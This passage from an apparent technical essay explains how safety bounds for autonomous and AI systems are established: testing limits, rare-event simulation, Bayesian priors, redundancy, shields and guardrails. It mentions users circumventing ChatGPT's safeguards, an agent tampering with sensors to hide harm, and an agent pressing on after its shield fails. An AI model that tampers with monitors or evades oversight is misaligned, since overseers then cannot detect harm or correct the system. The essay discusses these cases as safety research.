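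The first row applies the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show that the cars are safe before release by test-driving alone.

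By the end of June 2026, ten years later, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but less than every figure for deaths.

The evidence on serious crashes is good. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes against an expected 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of a 95% interval, about 8.8 crashes, would be 85% below the human benchmark. Detecting a difference this large takes far less data than detecting the 20% improvement in the table. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found an 81% lower rate of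 injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's own figure is 82%.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still too few to assess deaths alone. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the smallest test in the table. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately from serious injuries because, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), it hasn't driven enough miles to isolate fatal crashes. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June. At that pace, it would reach 8.8 billion miles in a little over 40 years, or sooner if the fleet grows.

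Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, in cities with little or no snow. Because it excludes freeways, it provides no evidence about the closed freeway lanes that led to the recalls.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

Computers can now run billions of simulated trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this eases the purely statistical limit. The doubt is then whether the test setup is realistic and whether the program that judges each run recognises every failure.

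Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs further. One form of it, importance sampling, makes the dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change. Suppose the robot hits a worker only if a wheel slips, the brake fails and the worker is standing in the way. Each of these has an independent probability of one in 1,000 per pass, so the risk is one in a billion, and an ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to see a few accidents. The designer instead raises each probability to 1/2, so that one run in eight ends in an accident. Each accident then counts with the weight

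(0.001 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹

which is how much more rarely that combination occurs in the original model. The average over all runs is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as it should be. With only 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 8% of the estimate.

This works because the designer knew which events to make more frequent. Suppose the simulator also contains a software fault that causes an accident by itself in one pass in a million. If the designer doesn't make this fault more frequent, 1,000 runs will miss it 99.9% of the time. When they miss it, the estimate will still be about one in a billion with a small standard error, although the true risk is 1,000 times higher.

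Splitting requires the designer to define a series of stages on the way to an accident, such as ever smaller distances between the robot and a worker, but not to list the possible causes. The program simulates many runs, copies the ones that reach the first stage, continues the copies with fresh randomness, and repeats this at every stage. With nine stages and a one-in-ten chance of reaching each from the one before, the risk is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs per stage, or 9,000 in total, would estimate this risk with a standard error of roughly 30% of its value.

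Splitting works only when failures develop gradually. A robot that drifts towards a worker passes through the intermediate stages, but one whose camera misreads a single image may go from normal operation to an accident in one step. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper explains why this is a problem for software in general, whose failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

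Neither method reduces the simulator's error. For a target failure probability of one in a billion, that error would have to be well below one in a billion for the probabilities of the relevant events, and nobody can check that without observing those events in reality.

### Counting the evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses only the test record, but nobody builds an aircraft or a driverless car without precautions. A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock's framing on these grounds. It argues that a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence the developer could already justify.

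Bayesian statistics can combine the two, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. The result depends heavily on this prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with a prior representing near-total ignorance, a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. In another of their examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before the test that the program meets that target.

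Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The developer has to justify only one statement, for example "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the least favourable one. Let θ be the prior confidence, here 90%, and let p be the larger failure rate that the developer wants to rule out. The least favourable prior places the probability θ exactly at ε, where a good system looks as bad as the statement allows. It places the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

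confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For a driverless car, let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. Without prior evidence, reaching 95% confidence that the car's death rate is at most p takes 275 million miles without a death. Starting with 90% confidence that the rate is at most ε reduces this to about 76 million miles. Starting with 50% confidence, it takes about 300 million, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the miles needed.

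A feasible test adds little confidence that a program meets the aviation target of one failure per billion hours. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the program has no faults (ε = 0). A million hours without a failure would raise their confidence that it meets the target from 90% to 90.009%. Reaching 95% would take about 750 million failure-free hours.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the prior confidence, which needs justification. A good track record helps only moderately. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next attempt an 11/12 (92%) chance of success. This also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones. A formal proof can support the claim that a small program has no faults, which makes the approach more promising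 for a shield's decision logic than for the neural network the shield supervises. But the proof applies to a model of the environment, and the model can be wrong.

The test miles must also remain relevant. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers a best case, "invariance of everything", in which neither the car nor its use changes. A company that regularly updates its software and expands into new cities doesn't meet this condition, so it would need a further argument that the old miles still apply.

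### Redundant safeguards

Another way to avoid billions of tests is to combine several safeguards that each need only thousands. If a shield and a separate emergency stop each fail in one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one situation in a million. About 3,000 successful tests of each would establish roughly this joint failure rate, whereas testing the combination directly would take three million.

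For software, the usual version of this idea is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification and let the programs vote. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect for three programs that each fail in one execution in a million. If the programs run once per second and fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, they put that probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

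The evidence suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together so often that the researchers could reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Programs written by separate teams can fail together more often than independence predicts because the teams sometimes make the same mistake. This can also happen without any shared mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on its own random 10% of these and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 1% × 10% × 10%,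 or one in 10,000.

Redundancy still helps. In this example, requiring both programs to fail reduces the risk by a factor of ten, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that such designs can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than a single version. But the designer can't calculate the joint risk by multiplying the failure rates. If one in 100 failures of the shield and the emergency stop has a cause that disables both, the joint risk is about ten times the product of their failure rates. A shield, its backup policy and its runtime monitor can easily share such causes when they rely on the same camera, simulator or training data. A mechanical speed limiter shares fewer causes of failure with them, although a wet floor could still make all four ineffective.

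Measuring the dependence directly requires as much testing as the redundancy was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in ten million hours, about 300 times as often. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and could easily conclude that the programs were independent.

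## Whether a probability bound suits irreversible catastrophes

In an MDP, a state is irreversible if no policy leads from it back to acceptable states. If the robot drops a load, somebody can pick it up and the next pass starts as usual, but nothing the robot or the operator does later can make up for crushing a person. Breaking a cup isn't irreversible in this sense, even though the cup can't be restored, because a warehouse with a broken cup on the floor is still acceptable. In practice the definition also needs a time limit, so that a state counts as irreversible if the only route back takes a thousand years.

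A probability bound always leaves some chance of entering an irreversible catastrophic state. There are at least four reasons to doubt that such a bound is the right kind of assurance, and each has a reasonable answer.

### Learning without a second chance

Many of the methods described so far improve by making mistakes. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, widens its margin only after a miss. Most of learning theory works the same way. It usually measures regret, the amount by which an agent does worse than some reference policy, and aims for the average regret per step to approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps makes them on only 0.1% of steps, but if such mistakes are fatal, it cannot continue after the first one.

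*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart without trying one. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that somebody resets it. Some compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because all actions there are equally bad.

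A shield can partly avoid this problem by treating every approach within 50 cm of a person as an error and recalibrating on these near misses, because everyone survives them. A rising rate of near misses can then warn the operator before anybody is hurt. But suppose the robot comes this close once in 1,000 passes, and one near miss in 1,000 ends in a collision, so the risk is one in a million per pass. Showing that near misses lead to collisions no more often than this requires about 3,000 near misses without a collision. The robot would need three million passes to produce that many, the same number needed to test for collisions directly.

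The agent can also ask before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give it a mentor, such as a human driver in a self-driving car. At each step t the agent sees an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ itself or asks, in which case it takes the mentor's action mₜ. Let μₜ be the probability that an action causes no catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities, and regret compares the two products:

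regret = μ₁(x₁, m₁) · … · μ_T(x_T, m_T) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The goal is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. The regret goal is much stricter than the usual one because it limits the total extra risk over all steps instead of the average per step.

The agent never observes the probabilities, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that if the agent takes the action the mentor chose for a similar input, its chance of surviving the step falls by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

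Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is useless in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. In at least 9,000 sections, the agent never asks and can only guess. A wrong guess lowers the chance of surviving that step by at most 0.005 percentage points, and by half that on average. But the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it with a survival chance of roughly 0.001%, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

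The positive theorem adds an assumption that rules out such cases. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Technically, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that never concentrate too heavily in a small region. (Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in a class can assign actions to inputs.) For inputs described by n numbers within a bounded region, their algorithm then achieves

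expected regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

expected number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T

The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate policy and lowers the weights of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. It mostly follows the heavily weighted policies, but it asks the mentor at random now and then, and whenever no earlier example with the same action is close to the current input. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking when no such example is close limits the harm a mistake can do.

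These rates are slow. With n = 10 and T at a billion, the bound still allows the agent to ask the mentor on about 61% of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real agents might ask far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The local generalization assumption also excludes cases where two nearly identical situations need opposite actions and the wrong one is fatal. Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be reckless. The paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

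The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that also have to earn reward in MDPs with irreversible transitions. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but then follows a separate path, so an agent that ends up in Hell no longer counts as a success. Under similar assumptions, both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero. A shield could therefore ask a person as its fallback action in unfamiliar states, provided that the person can answer in time.

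### When the model may be wrong

A calculated risk of one in a million holds only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this out with the law of total probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a shield's model gives a risk of one in a million but has a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and a wrong model means a 1% risk. Then

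P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the calculated risk to one in a billion would barely change the total. The designer can reduce the second term only by making the model more reliable or its failure less dangerous.

Part of this floor is δ, the chance of an unlucky data set. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million takes only about 4.6 times as many failure-free trials. But δ doesn't include the chance that the environment has changed or that the model leaves out something important.

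Even careful arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

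Stated probabilities can be much smaller than this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A number that small tells us almost nothing about the actual risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger.

Switching to an absolute guarantee doesn't remove the floor. A proof that X is impossible given A sets P(X | A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged. For example, the water-tank shield's guarantee depends on the assumed limit on inflow.

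A second, independent safety argument does help. Suppose each of two arguments limits the risk to one in a million when sound and has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed with probability one in 10,000. If the risk is 1% in that case, the total risk is at most about two in a million. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the total rises to about 11 in a million.

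The later safety report for the LHC has this structure, in which each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. It first argues that several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost at once. If they don't, they could threaten the Earth only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely. If they do shed it quickly, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

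Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not count against harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They accept that their argument for the formula may also be flawed. But even a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million gives an overall estimate of about one in ten million.

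### How bad the failure is

A risk threshold counts violations regardless of their severity. If the specification covers both dented shelves and injured people, a 1% limit treats a policy that dents a shelf in 1% of passes the same as one that injures somebody in 1% of passes. The obvious fix is to limit the expected loss, which weights each outcome by its severity.

Suppose a pass ends in a drop costing $200 with probability 1.9%, and in an injury that the operator values at $50,000 with probability 0.1%. The expected loss is

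0.019 × $200 + 0.001 × $50,000 = $53.80

Injuries account for 93% of this, although drops are 19 times as common. The calculation requires measuring all harms on a common scale, which people may reasonably refuse to accept. It also requires a largest possible loss. If no loss exceeds B, keeping the total probability of harm at or below b/B keeps the expected loss at or below b.

Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They regard such a low figure as unwarranted without further argument.

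*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) turns this into a principle for public decisions, that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which people should start to worry. Anyone could then block any project by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. The paper replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for it are far from tiny. This is a fair reply for AI, but it leaves open what to do when a probability really is tiny. If someone assigns an infinite loss to human extinction, every positive probability gives an infinite expected loss, so the criterion no longer distinguishes small risks from large ones.

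Expected loss also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths like one certain death. A designer who worries more about the large accident can limit the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst 1% of passes in the example, this is

(0.1 × $50,000 + 0.9 × $200) / 1 = $5,180

because injuries make up a tenth of those passes and drops the rest. If each injury cost $500,000, the figure would rise to $50,180, while the probability of a violation would stay at 2%. For any distribution of losses, CVaR is the smallest value over all c of

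c + (average of max(loss − c, 0)) / α

Here c = $200 gives the same $5,180. This form is convenient because a program can optimize c together with the policy. Chang and Ahmed's driving planner, described earlier, uses an average of this kind over sampled futures.

Estimating the CVaR takes a lot of data, because only the worst 100 of 10,000 simulated passes count towards the average. Suppose each pass also has a one-in-a-million chance of a fire costing $100 million. That would add about $10,000 to the CVaR, but 99% of the time no fire would occur in 10,000 simulated passes. Without a limit on the largest possible loss, no number of samples can bound either the expected loss or the CVaR.

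### Risks that repeat forever

A robot that keeps taking the same risk, with no end date, will almost surely cause a catastrophe eventually. This follows only if the risk doesn't shrink over time. By the union bound, the risk over an unlimited lifetime is at most the sum of the yearly risks, and a sum of infinitely many positive numbers can be finite. Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield already divides its tolerance this way for runs without a fixed end. Suppose the lifetime budget is 1%. The operator could halve the allowance every year, or allow 1%/(k(k + 1)) in year k:

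| Year | Halving every year | 1%/(k(k + 1)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 600 |
| 10 | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 105 million | 1 in 42,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10³² | 1 in a million |
| Total over all years | 1% | 1% |

The total for the slower series follows from 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1). When the first n terms are added, everything cancels except 1 and −1/(n + 1), so the first n years use 1% × (1 − 1/(n + 1)) of risk.

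By the rule of three, k years without a catastrophe limit the yearly risk to about 3/k. The sum 3/1 + 3/2 + 3/3 + … grows without limit, so a robot's own record can't justify a finite lifetime risk budget if it operates indefinitely. Demonstrating that the risk is within the tenth year's allowance in the slower series would take about 33,000 failure-free years of comparable operation. The operator has to reduce the risk over time, for example by taking the dangerous route less often, or set an end date. Over a planned life of 30 years, a 1% budget allows a yearly risk of about one in 3,000.

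Inaction carries risk too, and that risk also repeats. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British government research programme, gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Such a limit is useful when nobody can bring the background risk to zero, but whether an action meets it depends on what "doing nothing" means. For a robot already carrying a load past a worker, freezing may be worse than continuing.

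### Guaranteed safe AI

Quantitative bounds can be justified without showing that they remove all risk. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that testing alone can't show that they do. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

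A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

A probabilistic shield has the same components on a small scale. Its MDP or simulator is the world model, and its risk calculation is the verifier. The proposal covers much larger world models, which can include people, economies and ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. The ranking starts with no explicit model and moves up through trained black-box simulators and learned causal models that experts can test or audit, with models proven to follow from the laws of physics near the top. The image-based shields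 described earlier use black-box simulators. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each one, much as an absolute shield allows for every move by its opponent.

The world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 37% over a million steps.

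Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that such methods will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

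Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers informal assurances, but it is less convincing when nobody can check the assumptions, as with a model of how millions of people will respond to a new technology. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might be unable to audit such an AI's model, and an agent without an accurate plan can still do irreversible harm by accident.

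The British programme has moved away from its original aim of building consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its applications now start with cybersecurity. It doesn't present the change as a failure of the mathematics, but the change suggests that formal guarantees will arrive for software and machinery well before they do for AI acting freely in the world.

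### Bounding harm over plausible theories

Several theories often fit the data but disagree about the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail gives every theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories by probability, highest first, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It estimates the risk of an action as the highest risk that any remaining theory gives.

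Suppose the operator has four theories about a ramp:

| Drop risk under the theory | Current probability | Share of the combined probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 70% | 100% |
| 5% | 25% | 26% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 3.7%, so a shield that compared this average with a 6% threshold would permit the ramp. With α = 1%, the guardrail keeps the theories with probabilities of 20% or more and blocks the ramp.

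By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the calculated risk never falls below the true risk for any action. The proof uses the same betting argument as an e-process. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α, and the guardrail keeps the true theory. The data don't have to be independent, and the agent's own actions may influence them.

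The difficulty is that the α required depends on the true theory's prior. For 95% confidence, α = 1% is small enough only if that prior was above 20%. If it was just over 1%, α would have to be about 0.05%. The guardrail would then keep the 90% theory as well and block the ramp, even if everyone thought that theory absurd. If the true theory isn't on the list, the theorem gives no guarantee, which is again the floor set by model uncertainty. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a sceptical note on the bound, asks whether anyone can enforce a guarantee's conditions without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

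Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent has to work out which of 1,024 reward rules applies, and an episode lasts at most 25 steps. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1, because it rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time. The experiment illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward fairly, but it gives no evidence yet that the safety gained from pessimism justifies the lost reward in practice.

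They also list open problems, including how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate. Another directly concerns irreversibility. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories under consideration until then, so it can block the first tampering attempt if the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harm.

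Researchers later tried to build a predictor that has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability of statements and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from giving it, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, exceed those from staying silent by more than a set threshold. Like the relative shields described earlier, this limits the increase in risk but does not limit the total risk. A threshold of ln 2 permits a risk of about 0.2% if staying silent has a risk of 0.1%, but 46% if staying silent has a risk of 30%.

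By their theorem, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. The argument that they are rare applies to harms that require many coordinated wrong answers. It explicitly excludes misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the guarantee doesn't cover a catastrophe that a single honest error can cause. It also doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal, because safety is relative to what the data support. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats such a predictor as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

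### Numerical targets and design rules in aviation

Aviation regulators have accepted probability targets for irreversible accidents for decades, but never as the only requirement. According to the reference article *AC 25.1309-1*, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures with more severe results to be less likely, and catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". Designers therefore have a separate limit for each class of harm and don't have to put a price on a crash.

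FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) adds rules about the design itself. Engineers have to assume that failures happen, and that others follow on the same flight unless the joint probability is extremely low. The guidance lists several principles of fail-safe design, such as high-quality parts and backup systems, and warns that relying on only one is "seldom adequate". The current version, *AC 25.1309-1B* (August 2024), has sections on calculating the average probability of failure per flight hour and on justifying the analysis's assumptions and data.

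In the warehouse, this would mean limiting the probability of crushing a person to, say, one in a million per pass, and requiring the designer to assume the shield has failed and check what happens next. If a mechanical limiter keeps the robot slow enough that people survive a collision, the outcome depends much less on whether the shield's probabilities were right. The requirement is harder to apply to an AI agent with access to a company's computers, because the agent may keep looking for ways to finish its task after the shield fails.
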